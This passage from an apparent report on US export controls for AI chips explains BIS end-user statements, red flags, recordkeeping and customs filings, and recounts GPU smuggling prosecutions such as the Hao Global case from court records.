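| Promise not to rent to Chinese-headquartered companies for AI training | Buyer, if it is a cloud provider | Existing contracts, if the buyer shows them | Future customers |
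| Promise to obey the EAR and pass the terms on | Buyer | Very little in advance | Nearly all of it |
| Signatory's name, title, phone, email, signature and date | Signatory | Whether that person works there | Whether that person knows the facts |

Even a careful distributor may not learn who the end user is from such a form, because BIS asks a customer that is not the end user to name the "known" end user. A reseller buying for stock may not have one yet and can truthfully leave the line empty. The list also omits serial numbers, so unless the seller adds them, the statement gives a quantity of servers but doesn't identify individual machines.

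### When a seller may rely on the buyer's word

*Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, sets out how far a seller must question a customer's statements. The seller first looks for red flags, meaning facts about an order that suggest an improper end user, end use or destination. If there are none, it may rely on what the customer says and repeat it in its export papers. It has no general duty to "go behind" the customer's account, unless another part of the EAR expressly requires it.

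If there is a red flag, the seller must inquire and then reassess everything it has learned. If the answers explain the red flag, the seller may go ahead. If they don't, it should refuse the order or submit the facts to BIS, normally in a licence application. A seller that ships anyway risks being found to have had "knowledge" of a violation, in the broad sense described earlier.

The guidance also forbids sellers from keeping themselves ignorant, for instance by telling sales staff to stop customers from talking about the real destination. BIS can treat what one employee knows as the company's own knowledge, so the company needs a way to get suspicious facts from sales staff to senior people who can judge them. Having no such procedure may itself count as "self-blinding".

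Most of the general red flags concern ordinary commercial behaviour. For example, a small bakery orders several sophisticated lasers, or a customer offers cash for equipment that buyers normally finance. Others include declining routine installation, giving vague delivery dates, and naming a freight forwarder as the final destination. One of the newer flags, which matters more to distributors, covers orders whose ultimate owner or user is uncertain, particularly for goods where the seller would normally know. BIS gives advanced computing items as an example. A large GPU order for an unnamed customer is therefore a reason to ask questions, although resellers often buy for unnamed customers.

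A further flag, about part-ownership by listed companies, came with the 50 percent rule, and BIS has suspended it along with the rule.

### The May 2025 red flags for advanced chips

The 2025 guidance adds red flags specific to restricted GPUs:

- The customer received no such chips before October 2022, or has received far more since then.
- It gives only a home address, for an order too large for personal use.
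- It has almost no presence online, or its English website differs suspiciously from the version in another language.
- The seller can't find out where the goods will end up, or where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters.
- The consignee is a business with no evident need for many GPUs, such as a freight forwarder or mail center.
- The customer shares an address with a listed party, or has a similar one.
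- The end user's address is a law office, virtual office or shipping depot.
- The purchaser is in a country for which the chips need a licence.
- The data center cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run the equipment.
- A cloud provider cannot confirm that its users do not have their headquarters in China.

BIS also recommends that sellers check whether a new customer was incorporated after October 2022, who owns it, and whether the order fits its business. The seller should tell the customer in advance which destinations need a licence and ask for a certification like the one above. The data center should attest in writing that the end user may operate there and that the site can run the servers. BIS calls it good practice to visit the site or send an independent auditor, and it wants extra scrutiny for sites that can run more than 10 megawatts of such servers.

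The first red flag fits almost every AI company founded since 2022, most of which are presumably honest, so a red flag by itself is not much evidence of smuggling. But it does trigger the duty to inquire, so a distributor can seldom rely on an unchecked statement for a large GPU order from a new customer. The duty to investigate data-center customers, which the Bureau of Industry and Security added in November 2026, applies even if nothing about the order looks odd.

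### An invented order

Suppose a distributor in California receives an order for 100 eight-GPU H200 servers from Tala Ridge Compute, a fictional company in Manila. Exports to the Philippines need a licence only if the buyer or intended use triggers the requirement, and a search of the government lists finds no match.

Tala Ridge was incorporated in March 2025 and has never bought such servers. Its statement says it will install them on one floor of an office building and sell "cloud services to regional customers". It wants the distributor to deliver to a freight forwarder's warehouse and declines installation. Its only shareholder is a Singapore company, and the line for the ultimate parent is blank.

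The power supply is easy to check. A server of this kind draws roughly 10 kilowatts at full load, and cooling and electrical losses might add 30 per cent, so 100 servers need about 1,300 kilowatts. The building's manager says the floor has a supply of 400 kilowatts. That is enough for about 30 servers, which leaves no plausible location for the other 70.

The order also has a total TPP of 100 × 126,656 = 12,665,600, slightly above the 12,000,000 threshold in the November rule. If Tala Ridge means to rent all of it to Chinese companies, the sale needs a licence even if nobody in China owns a share of the buyer. (The whole order would use far less than 10 megawatts, so a distributor that worried only about sites above that size would miss this.)

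| Fact | What the distributor should ask for | What would settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No ultimate parent named | Ownership records up to the people at the top | Owners and headquarters outside D:5 countries and Macau |
| Too little power | A letter from the data center's operator, then a visit or an audit | A site that can run all 100 servers and a confirmed lease |
| Delivery to a warehouse | The reason, and the date and address of onward delivery | Delivery straight to the data center |
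| Unnamed cloud customers | Their names and headquarters, and how Tala Ridge vets new ones | Contracts with companies that have no Chinese parent |
| No installation wanted | Who will install and maintain the servers | A contractor who confirms the job |

The distributor should keep its questions and the answers, with dates, and note how it checked each answer. If it calls the data center, it should look up the number itself rather than use the one on the form. The person who decides should write down why.

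Suppose Tala Ridge replies that it has moved the project to a commercial data center with 2 megawatts to spare. The operator confirms the lease, Tala Ridge's owners are a family in Manila, and its first customers are two Philippine banks. A contractor confirms the installation, and the servers will go straight to the site. The distributor can then reasonably ship. If the ownership records instead lead to a parent company in Shenzhen, the distributor needs a licence, which BIS will presumably refuse.

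A partial answer is harder to handle. Tala Ridge might cut the order to 30 servers but say that its parent's identity is confidential. The order would then fit the building, but the distributor still could not apply the headquarters test, so it should refuse the sale or take the facts to BIS. A salesperson who suggested sending in a new form without the details that raised concerns would make things worse, since BIS usually treats deliberate blindness as an aggravating factor.

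### What a signed statement proves

Suppose the distributor ships after getting satisfactory answers, and a year later investigators find 40 of the servers in Shenzhen. The end-user statement was poor evidence of where they were. Someone signed it before delivery, while the servers were still in California, so even an honest signatory could only describe a plan, and moving the servers later required no change to the document. A dishonest signatory could also have copied the address of a real data center from its website.

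But the statement is now useful to a prosecutor, because it records a specific claim by a named person on a specific date. Investigators can compare it with the lease, the shipping papers and the servers themselves. If the distributor's form also explained that sending the servers to China required a licence, the buyer will find it hard to claim not to have known.

An end-user statement is most useful when it is specific. "Installed on the third floor of this building, for these two customers" is easy to disprove, but "for use in our business" could describe almost any use. A prosecutor may also have to show that the claim was false when the buyer made it, and the buyer can say that its plans changed later. A distributor can weaken that defence by requiring the buyer to report changes, as Form BIS-711 does.

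Several provisions make such lies punishable. Section 764.2(g) of the EAR forbids making false statements or concealing material facts in export control documents or to carry out an export. It covers statements that reach US officials through another person, such as a seller who unknowingly repeats the buyer's lie in a customs filing. Under BIS's rules on supporting documents, misrepresentation can lead to administrative or criminal action. The general federal false-statement law, 18 U.S.C. § 1001, applies to knowing and wilful lies about material facts in matters within the US government's jurisdiction. These provisions apply less clearly to a false form that stays in the distributor's records and doesn't influence any of its filings, though the form can still help show what the buyer intended.

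### Complaints about Nvidia's own checks

In autumn 2026, the debate over who must question buyers' statements extended to Nvidia itself. Dent (2026) reported on 2 October in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* that US officials had pointed to gaps in the company's due diligence. In November, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Treasury Secretary questions whether Nvidia knowingly sold AI GPUs*, the Treasury Secretary questioned whether Nvidia had knowingly sold GPUs to shell companies and said that anyone at the company who had done so should be held accountable.

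Members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee interviewed Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a day later its top lawyer, Tim Teter. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said that Huang had named Teter as the person in charge of export compliance and that Teter had said it "really wasn't him". The Republican chairman, Brian Mast, thought Nvidia probably had the controls of a video-game chip company, according to *Nvidia lawyer's comments show no one oversaw export controls, US lawmakers say* (2026). These are politicians' summaries of closed-door interviews, so they deserve some caution. If accurate, they describe the weakness BIS's guidance warns about, where employees may know things that no responsible senior person considers.

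Huang's public answer has changed. In May 2025 he said that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", noted that one of Nvidia's big systems weighs nearly two tonnes, and said that buyers monitored themselves carefully. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that computers with Nvidia chips were, regrettably, being smuggled, which he attributed to a "complicated and vast" supply chain with "sources of leakages" along the way. Carlo Caro quotes both statements in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026), a commentary first published in Fortune, and argues that Nvidia built its business so that it never had to ask where its chips went.

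The supply chain is long, and Nvidia is generally not liable for a resale it did not know about. That is only a partial defence, because a company can still ask its direct customers more questions. Some of the complaints also do not concern hidden buyers. The House committee said in November that Nvidia had sold, with the Commerce Department's approval, at least 879,000 chips to companies linked to China's military, according to Appel (2026), in *Investigations of Nvidia mount amid growing questions of AI chip sales*. If so, better end-user statements would have made little difference to those sales unless the applications concealed the military links.

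Insiders told CBS News that chip-smuggling cases "died inside Commerce" and that investigators there had turned to the FBI (*Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*, 2026). The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book" in the inquiry into Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company. No charges in that inquiry were public as of 1 December, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

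According to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list in June, the same month BIS agents and Singaporean police visited the company and interviewed its chief executive. The dates suggest, but do not prove, that the government's request prompted Nvidia's decision. Other suppliers could not have learned of that decision from the public lists, which did not include Megaspeed until about 17 months later.

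## The records sellers must keep and who can read them

Requests like the one Commerce sent Nvidia about Megaspeed work only if companies still have their files. Part 762 of the EAR requires them to keep export records for at least five years. The government also has its own records, the customs filings required before most commercial goods leave the country. Officials can search these filings easily, but each contains much less information than the sellers' files. Those files are spread across many companies, so an investigator has to know which companies to ask.

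### Who has to keep what

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 762* applies to exports from the United States and to any "known" reexport, in-country transfer, transshipment or diversion of the same goods. A reseller that hears its Malaysian customer has moved a server to China must keep any records it has of the move, but Part 762 does not require it to find out whether such moves have happened.

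Anyone under US jurisdiction who takes part in the transaction, as a principal or an agent, must keep records. A freight forwarder therefore has to keep its own file, even though it never owns the GPUs. People abroad must also keep records if another part of the EAR requires it.

A distributor's sale to an American reseller is not an export, so it is less clear that Part 762 applies. The list of covered transactions ends with "any other transactions subject to the EAR", which BIS could read as including a domestic sale of restricted GPUs, especially if the distributor knew they were going abroad. The distributor will normally keep the invoice for tax and accounting reasons, but those reasons don't require it to keep a salesperson's notes on where the buyer meant to send the servers.

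For exports, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 762.2 Records to be retained* requires sellers to keep memoranda, notes, correspondence, contracts and financial records along with the formal export papers. A March 2020 copy of the whole part, OMB.report's *EAR Part 762*, also includes a catch-all for other records that a company "made or obtained" about the transaction. Screening logs and voluntary end-user statements fit that description, as does a chat message in which a salesperson mentions that the customer's real office is in Shenzhen.

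But the general duty is to keep records, not to create them. A seller that settled everything by phone and wrote nothing down has little to keep. (One exception is for documents that a company submitted through SNAP-R, BIS's online application system. It need not keep copies, because BIS has them.)

The 2020 text also exempts 36 kinds of document, including packing-material certificates, check request forms and warranty certificates. The warranty exemption could make GPUs harder to trace, because a warranty record may connect a serial number to the customer that has the machine after delivery. Exporters must still keep warranty certificates for certain firearms if the address is abroad, but BIS made no such exception for GPUs. Many sellers presumably keep warranty records anyway to handle claims.

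The recordkeeping rules only partly cover refused orders. A seller need not keep a record of a preliminary inquiry it turned down, unless a reasonably prudent exporter would have thought the deal likely to lead to a violation. Even then, the seller has no general duty to report the inquiry to BIS, and the buyer can go to another distributor that has no file on them.

A company that keeps digital images instead of the originals must use a system that preserves the first version of each document and logs later changes and who made them. This makes it harder to alter an end-user statement after investigators contact the company. The system must also be able to find all the documents on a transaction by a party's name, a country or a document number. It doesn't have to support searches by serial number, so an investigator who has only a server's serial number may need someone to go through the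 packing lists.

### When the five years start

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 762.6 Period of retention* requires companies to keep export records for five years after the export, any known reexport, in-country transfer, transshipment or diversion, or any other end to the transaction, whichever comes last.

A reseller can lawfully destroy its records of a diverted server sooner if it never learns of the diversion. If it exports a server on 2 March 2026 and hears nothing more about it, it may discard the file after 2 March 2031, even if the buyer has since moved the server to China. If it learns in 2029 that the buyer moved the server there on 10 February of that year, it must keep the file until 10 February 2034, almost three years longer.

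The controls on these GPUs began in October 2022, so the five-year retention period has not yet ended for any export made under them. Sellers can discard the earliest records in October 2027, unless a later event has extended the period.

A company also may not destroy records that any government agency has requested, even informally, without that agency's written permission. This applies even after the five years are over. Commerce's request to Nvidia in May 2025 would have protected the Megaspeed records it covered without the need for a court order.

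Sellers must keep sanctions records for longer. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, which runs most US sanctions, raised its requirement from five years to ten on 12 March 2025, according to the trade consultant Michael Ford. The change matches the government's time limit for bringing a sanctions case, which also doubled. The five-year rule still applies to records of an ordinary H200 sale that involves no sanctioned party, though a company with both kinds of record may find it simpler to keep everything for ten.

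Records supporting the customs filing have a third retention period. CustomsMobile's *Retention of export information and the authority to require production of documents* gives it as five years from the date of export, with no extension if the goods are later diverted. If another agency requires a longer period, the longer one applies, so the EAR's period normally governs for a diverted GPU.

The November 2026 chip rule also amends Part 762. The rule's summary lists no change to the five-year period. The amendment may do little more than add the rule's new report to Part 762's long list of cross-references to record-keeping duties elsewhere in the EAR, but a compliance officer should work from the amended text.

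### Who can demand the records

Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) officials can ask a company in the United States to produce the records that the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) require, and can inspect and copy them free of charge. The May 2025 version of BIS's *§ 762.7 Producing and inspecting records* gives the same power to other US officials whom BIS designates. The 2020 version let officials of any US agency ask.

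Investigators from BIS's Office of Export Enforcement first encourage the company to cooperate. If it refuses, they can issue a subpoena for documents or testimony, and if it ignores the subpoena, the Commerce Department can ask a federal district court to enforce it. Ford treats 72 hours as the benchmark for a BIS inspection and suggests that exporters hold unannounced drills to see whether staff can find a file in that time.

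The customs-filing rules also let the Census Bureau, Customs and Border Protection (CBP), Immigration and Customs Enforcement and BIS request invoices, orders, packing lists and correspondence about an export during the five-year retention period. In a criminal investigation, a grand jury can subpoena business records whether or not an export rule required the company to keep them. This power matters for domestic sales, where Part 762 is least certain to apply.

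The rules place a similar obligation on companies abroad. Under the 2020 text, those required to keep records "shall" make them available to US officials on request. But a US court has little power over a Malaysian reseller with no American office or assets. BIS can put a reseller that refuses on one of its lists, which may ruin the business without getting investigators the records. American investigators generally need the reseller's consent or its government's help to get them.

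### The customs filing

The filing, called Electronic Export Information (EEI), is required before goods leave if they need a licence or if the goods under one tariff code are worth more than $2,500, as any GPU server is. Most shipments to Canada are exempt unless they need a licence. The filer enters the data in the Automated Export System, which returns a reference number for the carrier.

The Census Bureau maintains the database of filings and compiles trade statistics from it. CBP uses the filings to choose shipments to inspect, and BIS uses them to look for violations. The filings are confidential. The American seller and its agent may not show one to a foreign person or government, so a Malaysian detective who wants to see one has to ask the U.S. government.

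The seller normally files or hires a forwarder to file. In a *routed export*, the foreign buyer arranges the shipment and authorises an agent in the United States, usually a freight forwarder, to file. Sales are often routed this way when the buyer collects the goods from the seller's warehouse. The seller must still give the agent some of the information, and the buyer's side supplies the rest.

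| Information in the filing | Who supplies it in a routed export |
| --- | --- |
| US seller's name, address and tax number | Seller |
| Description, tariff code, quantity and value of the goods | Seller |
| ECCN, or the technical facts needed to work it out | Seller |
| Licence details | Seller, unless the buyer has taken over responsibility for the licence |
| Ultimate consignee's name and address | Buyer's agent |
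| Whether the consignee is a direct consumer, a government body, a reseller or something else | Buyer's agent |
| Country of ultimate destination | Buyer's agent |
| Carrier, port and date of export | Buyer's agent |

The two most useful facts for tracing a GPU, its declared recipient and destination, thus come from an agent the buyer chose. The seller can ask the agent for a copy of the information the seller supplied, but has no right to the rest. The seller may believe its servers went to Kuala Lumpur without ever seeing what the agent declared. Ford advises exporters in general not to leave their record-keeping to a forwarder, but that advice is hard to follow fully in a routed export.

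In a routed export, the EAR treat the US seller as the exporter, responsible for getting any required licence, unless the foreign buyer agrees in writing to take on the licensing. The buyer's American agent then becomes the exporter, but the seller must still pass on anything it knows that affects whether the shipment needs a licence.

When exporters file honestly, a BIS analyst can list the declared shipments of 4A090 servers to Malaysia in a given month, total them by consignee, and notice a company that had never imported one before. To get the same list from private invoices, BIS would have to write to every American exporter and then remove duplicates where two of them had recorded the same sale.

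The database misses a lot, however. It has a field for the ultimate consignee but none for the end user, so a filer can truthfully name a Malaysian wholesaler, tick "reseller" and never identify who will use the servers. Filers can also lie by describing the servers as ordinary computer parts and omitting the correct ECCN. And because filings cover only goods leaving the United States, the database has no record of a server built in Taiwan and shipped to Singapore, even though the EAR apply to that server too.

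The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also can't easily check the filings against production. The December 2025 text of its *Part 743* requires chip foundries to report quarterly how many 3A090.a chips they sell to certain designers. But foundries can leave out designers on BIS's approved list, which includes Nvidia.

### Serial numbers and reports after delivery

The EAR do not generally require a GPU seller to record serial numbers, to give them to the government, or to check six months later whether the machines are still at the declared address. An exporter must keep a packing list that includes serial numbers, but a packing list that lists only "8 servers" is also sufficient.

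BIS requires more detail for some other products. Exporters of certain firearms must keep a record of each weapon's serial number, make, model and calibre. Companies that send more than 100 thermal cameras of a specified kind to certain friendly countries without a licence must report the consignee or end user, and the serial number of every camera that has one. BIS can therefore have a record of each thermal camera a German buyer receives, but it has no such record of the buyer's H200s.

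Exporters must also report to BIS when they ship computers above a performance threshold to Computer Tier 3, a group of countries that includes China. The report is due by the end of the following month and gives the end user's name and address, a contact there, the air waybill number, and the model and serial numbers. The threshold uses Adjusted Peak Performance, an older measure than TPP that is based on high-precision arithmetic. Some GPU servers may exceed it, but the rule doesn't cover shipments to Malaysia, which is not in Tier 3. The exporter reports only once, so the report isn't updated if the buyer later moves the server.

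Approved data centers abroad have reporting duties that continue after the chips arrive. Under the validated end-user programme, BIS vets a foreign site in advance, and suppliers can then ship specified goods there without a separate licence each time. BIS opened the programme to data centers in 2024 and asks approved operators for logs and semi-annual reports. The November rule amends the part of the EAR that contains the programme, so these terms may have changed. The operators are still reporting on themselves, but BIS can compare one report with the next or visit the site. Ordinary sellers have no similar records to offer because their role usually ends at delivery.

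### The report on US-headquartered buyers

The November rule added another reporting requirement, for sellers that ship without a licence to US-headquartered buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the exclusion for these buyers applies only "provided certain reporting requirements are met". A seller that doesn't meet them loses the exclusion and may have made an unlicensed export, even if its customer is headquartered in the US.

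The report goes to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which calls it an "Exclusion Note Submission". BIS has published the requirements on its website and warns that the instructions may change, so a seller should check them before each shipment for the report's required contents and deadline, and keep a dated copy of the version it followed.

Morrison Foerster notes that the reporting duty applies to reexporters and transferors as well as exporters. If a Singaporean wholesaler relies on the exclusion to send H200s to an American cloud company's site in Malaysia, the wholesaler must file the report. The American customs filing would not cover that shipment, so the report gives BIS new information. For a direct export from California, BIS would already have the consignee's name from the customs filing, so the report adds much only if it also covers details such as the installation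 address, the serial numbers or the companies that will rent the chips.

### Following 64 GPUs

The following sale is invented and set in June 2026, when a seller could still ship to most Malaysian companies without a licence. A distributor in California sells eight servers, each with eight H200s, to a reseller in Texas. The reseller sells them to a trading company in Penang for $2.4 million. The Penang company arranges the transport through a forwarder in Los Angeles, so this is a routed export. In August it sells the servers to a company in Shenzhen, which is using them by September.

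The table applies when everyone keeps ordinary commercial paperwork and the distributor, like many careful sellers, puts the servers' serial numbers on its packing list.

| Step | Document | Party it names | Who holds it | Can US officials compel it? | Does it identify individual chips? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distributor sells to Texas reseller | Invoice and packing list | Texas reseller | Distributor and reseller | Yes, by grand jury subpoena if not under Part 762 | No, but it identifies the eight servers |
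| Reseller sells to Penang company | Invoice, perhaps an end-user statement | Penang company and any end user it declares | Reseller and Penang company | Yes, from the reseller | No |
| Forwarder files with customs | Electronic Export Information | Reseller as seller, Penang company as ultimate consignee | Census Bureau, with access for CBP and BIS | They already have it | No |
| Forwarder books the flight | Air waybill | Shipper and Penang company | Forwarder and airline | Yes, from the forwarder | No, only packages and weight |
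| Penang company takes delivery | Malaysian import declaration and delivery receipt | Penang company | Malaysian customs, the company and its carrier | Not without Malaysian help or the company's consent | Probably not |
| Penang company sells to Shenzhen user | Invoice and shipping papers, if honest ones exist | Shenzhen company | Penang company and Shenzhen company | Hardly ever in practice | Possibly, if the user wanted serial numbers |

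The last record that the US government itself holds is the customs filing, which names no one further down the chain than the Penang company. American officials can get more details from the reseller and the forwarder, but neither knows about Shenzhen. The invoice that names the actual user is in the files of the two companies with the most reason to hide it. The reseller can discard its own papers in June 2031 if it never learns of the August sale.

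Working backwards is somewhat easier. Suppose that in 2028 investigators get a photograph of the label on one of the servers in Shenzhen. The server's maker can probably match the serial number to the distributor, whose packing list shows that the server went to the reseller in Texas. But the reseller's invoices give only quantities. If the reseller exported 20 identical servers that month, eight to Penang and 12 to two other customers, the invoices do not show which customer received the one in the photograph.

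The photograph is also weak evidence of which GPUs are inside. The number on the case identifies the server, and a technician can move its GPU boards to another machine. Each GPU normally has its own serial number, but to use it investigators would need access to the hardware or its software, as well as a seller's or manufacturer's record of which GPU went into which server.

The same sale in December 2026 would need a licence, and BIS could first ask the US embassy to check the proposed end user's address. But if the Penang company named a real local data center and BIS granted the licence, the papers for the August resale would still be in Penang and Shenzhen.

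## Cases that began with a sale inside the United States

In the invented example of the 64 GPUs, the paper trail ended in Malaysia, although every American company in the chain had filled in its papers honestly. In four real prosecutions, the lies allegedly began before the chips left the United States. The cases involve a dormant company in Texas, a Florida property firm with no completed deals, and two technology companies in the Los Angeles area. A domestic sale of restricted GPUs needs no licence, so a supplier could deliver them without BIS checking the buyer first.

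The Texas case has by far the fullest public record, and its central figure has pleaded guilty.

### Hao Global's orders from Lenovo

Alan Hao Hsu, a businessman in the Houston suburbs, had kept his company Hao Global dormant from 2014 until it became active in October 2024. According to Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025), the company agreed to pay $160,815,000 for 3,872 H100s and 3,160 H200s. That is an average of nearly $23,000 per GPU. The seller was Lenovo, the computer maker with headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina.

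The Wire China reconstructed the orders from court papers. Hao Global first ordered 60 baseboards, circuit boards that each carry eight GPUs, for $10.8 million. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance team that the end user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. In November a courier collected the boards from Lenovo's distribution center in North Carolina, took them to New York, and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong.

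Claiming that the boards would stay in the United States helped a smuggler, because a domestic sale required neither a licence nor a customs filing. Lenovo's paperwork could have been complete and still named the wrong end user. Within weeks, the courier had more accurate information about the boards' location than the seller did.

In January 2025 Hao Global ordered another 300 baseboards, with 2,400 GPUs, for $55.6 million. The real customer was Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company, which wired Hao Global $1.5 million on 15 January. Two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit. Lenovo therefore received the deposit from a Texas company. The transfer that identified the real customer was in Hao Global's bank records, which a seller does not normally see.

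This time Hsu named a different false end user, an AI company in Thailand. Lenovo has described its dealings with Hao Global as "a standard U.S. domestic sale" to a customer who falsified its identity, paperwork and compliance assurances. The Wire China found no indication in the court papers that Lenovo took part in the scheme. Lenovo's description is legally accurate, since it sold to a company in Texas, but it fits the January order less well because Hsu had told Lenovo that those boards were going abroad.

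Lenovo had some reason to be suspicious. A company with no recent business was ordering GPUs by the thousand, and Click2Houston reports that it gave vacant office suites in Sugar Land as its addresses. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) quotes the local US attorney, Nicholas Ganjei, who called it a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources". It is unclear how much of this Lenovo's staff knew. BIS did not publish its red flags for advanced chips until May 2025, after Hsu had placed these orders, but it had already told sellers in older guidance to question an order that did not fit the buyer's business. A visit to Sugar Land or a call to the Thai company might have been enough to confirm the suspicion.

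Lenovo says its compliance programme is rigorous and that it has cooperated fully with the authorities. Erich Grunewald, whose work on chip verification came up earlier, told The Wire China that the open question was whether Lenovo should have done better due diligence. That question seems fair, because although the false certifications explain why Lenovo believed it could sell, they don't explain why it believed Hao Global.

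In February 2025 BIS agents detained the first 32 baseboards of the January order in Atlanta. The shipment had "incorrect and misclassified shipping information", according to CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China*. According to *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a sworn statement by a BIS agent, Hao Global scheduled another pickup at the seller's distribution center on 14 March, and those GPUs reached a New York warehouse the next day. If nobody had told Lenovo, the seller, about the detention, its files lacked the most serious warning sign about this customer. Investigators often have good reasons to keep a detention quiet, but a seller who isn't told can go on supplying a customer whose goods BIS has already stopped.

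Prosecutors' $160 million figure covers chips that Hsu exported or tried to export. Fox puts Hao Global's actual purchases at $60 million or more. About $50 million worth reached China, according to Click2Houston, and the authorities stopped roughly another $100 million from leaving. Most of the $160 million was therefore for chips that were ordered but not smuggled out.

### "Adapters" for Toronto

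After the Atlanta detention, Hsu started sending the GPUs through warehouses around New York City. The account of what happened there comes mainly from complaints by two BIS agents. Fox's complaint accuses Benlin Yuan, the head of a Virginia data-center services company with a Chinese parent, and O'Neill's *Criminal Complaint* (2025) accuses Fanyue Gong, who owns a small technology company in Brooklyn. Both men have pleaded not guilty, so the agents' claims about them are allegations.

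A Chinese logistics firm sent the warehouse operator orders that gave the pallets' number, weight and dimensions but not their contents. Before each shipment left, men described as engineers came to "test and inspect" the goods. O'Neill alleges that Gong had hired them to cover the Nvidia labels with labels for "SANDKYAN", a brand that appears not to exist. One of them told an undercover agent that the new labels were for "export purposes", then said they had better not discuss it.

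The new labels on the boxes gave false serial and product numbers and a false country of origin. False serial numbers prevent the kind of tracing from a photographed label described earlier. When BIS later listed the equipment it had detained, it could not give the model of 23 Nvidia baseboards because somebody had altered their labels.

The customs filings were false as well. Between 12 March and 13 May 2025, a New York shipping company submitted a series of filings for exports described as an "adapter group", "adapter module" or "adapter board". It declared that no licence was required, left the ECCN blank and gave an air-freight facility near Toronto's airport as the ultimate destination. It named a company at a Colorado address as the US exporter. Agents who went there found a co-working space where nobody had heard of the exporter, and they could find no valid bank account or sign of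 business activity for it.

These filings were in the government's own database for up to two months before agents searched for them. A blank ECCN is suspicious, at least to Fox, who calls it a common way to hide what is in a shipment. But an analyst looking for GPU exports would search for the GPU classifications or for a plausible description of a server, and neither would find a pallet of adapters. The filings became useful once agents had seen the false labels and knew which words to look for. (Investigators were also a little lucky, since a truthful exporter of adapters to Canada might not have had to file at all.)

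The shipping company's papers were more revealing. Its bill of lading for three pallets of "adapter groups" in March named the Hong Kong logistics company as the ultimate consignee, and an invoice showed that the Colorado company had sold it 23 of the items. The Colorado company's contact person was an employee of a technology company in Shenzhen. Whoever prepared the documents disguised the goods much more thoroughly than the people, perhaps because the forwarder needed to know where to deliver the pallets and whom to call.

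None of these records started the warehouse investigation. On 10 May 2025, agents received information about pallets of Nvidia GPUs in New Jersey that were bound for China. The same day, a representative of the warehouse operator told them that 14 pallets were there and 26 more were coming. The representative had photographs of opened Nvidia boxes from an earlier inspection. Three days later, the agents removed all the goods, which were worth more than $30 million.

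The owners apparently thought that the undercover agent had stolen the goods. According to Fox, one of them offered $1 million for their return but wanted an inspection first, and Yuan helped organise six inspectors. The inspectors brought an inventory that listed 91 H200 baseboards, along with A100 modules, servers and other parts. BIS also counted 91 H200 baseboards, which would carry 728 GPUs. The alleged smugglers' own inventory was therefore much more accurate than the record they gave to customs.

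### Papers written after the seizure

On 3 June 2025 BIS sent a detention notice to a lawyer who said he represented the owner. Fox describes the group chats that followed, in which Yuan and managers at his company's Chinese parent discussed how to account for the goods. One document set out several possible supply chains, in which a Singapore company would buy the equipment from an American supplier and sell it to another Colorado company, which would lease it to Yuan's firm. According to a second document, the Colorado company was a shell that could not withstand close scrutiny, so it might need a simple website. Somebody would also have to "fill in" the missing contracts, purchase orders and invoices between the three companies once the group had settled on a route.

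A participant also explained how to complete the end-user paperwork. For the GPU modules, it was to list the end user as "USA", state that the goods would be kept as stock for maintenance, and give the purpose as backup for large computer simulations. Like the vague entries discussed earlier, these give no site or customer that an investigator could check.

Dates were harder to invent. According to the group's own summary, the real purchase orders ran from 3 March to 7 May and the invoices from 30 April to 9 May. Yuan allegedly pointed out in a voice message that if his company now became the customer, the dates on some of the documents would be wrong, and asked whether the manipulation would not be "quite obvious". An American supplier would normally have its own copies of the originals, which the buyer couldn't alter. This is a modest benefit of requiring sellers to keep records for five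 years.

A separate pallet of 85 A100s, an older Nvidia data-center chip, shows how quickly export papers can change. A Singapore company bought the chips from a Massachusetts retailer, and they went to the Virginia office of Yuan's company. An employee there who was helping investigators photographed the boxes and later gave agents the Nvidia labels he had removed. On 2 June a truck took the pallet to New Jersey. Agents found it there the next day, relabelled as "contactor controllers", with a packing slip for a German company. Registration papers showed that the same Shenzhen employee had registered the German company using his Chinese passport.

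By 6 June the pallet had a new forwarder and a booking to Taipei. The packing list, invoice and air waybill now described the chips as "PCIE modules", a general term for plug-in computer parts, and the Singapore company had signed end-user certifications. BIS detained the shipment that day. On 10 June agents opened the 26 boxes and found the 85 A100s, worth about $663,000. The seller's records correctly identified the Singapore company as the purchaser, but agents tracked the pallet through an informant and by following the truck. Neither complaint charges the Massachusetts retailer.

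### Pleas and a postponed trial in Houston

Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. Prosecutors announced the pleas that December as part of Operation Gatekeeper, their name for the whole investigation. Hsu faces up to 10 years in prison. The court set his sentencing for 18 February 2026, but public reporting does not make clear whether it went ahead or what sentence he received.

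Gong faces up to 10 years if convicted and Yuan up to 20. Their trial was due to begin on 15 June 2026, but a dispute about government policy delayed it. On the day prosecutors announced the case, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to approved customers in China. A defence lawyer argued that internal records of that decision might help show his client's innocence, and in early June Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors to produce White House communications, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). Hoyt had indicated he might dismiss the case if they refused.

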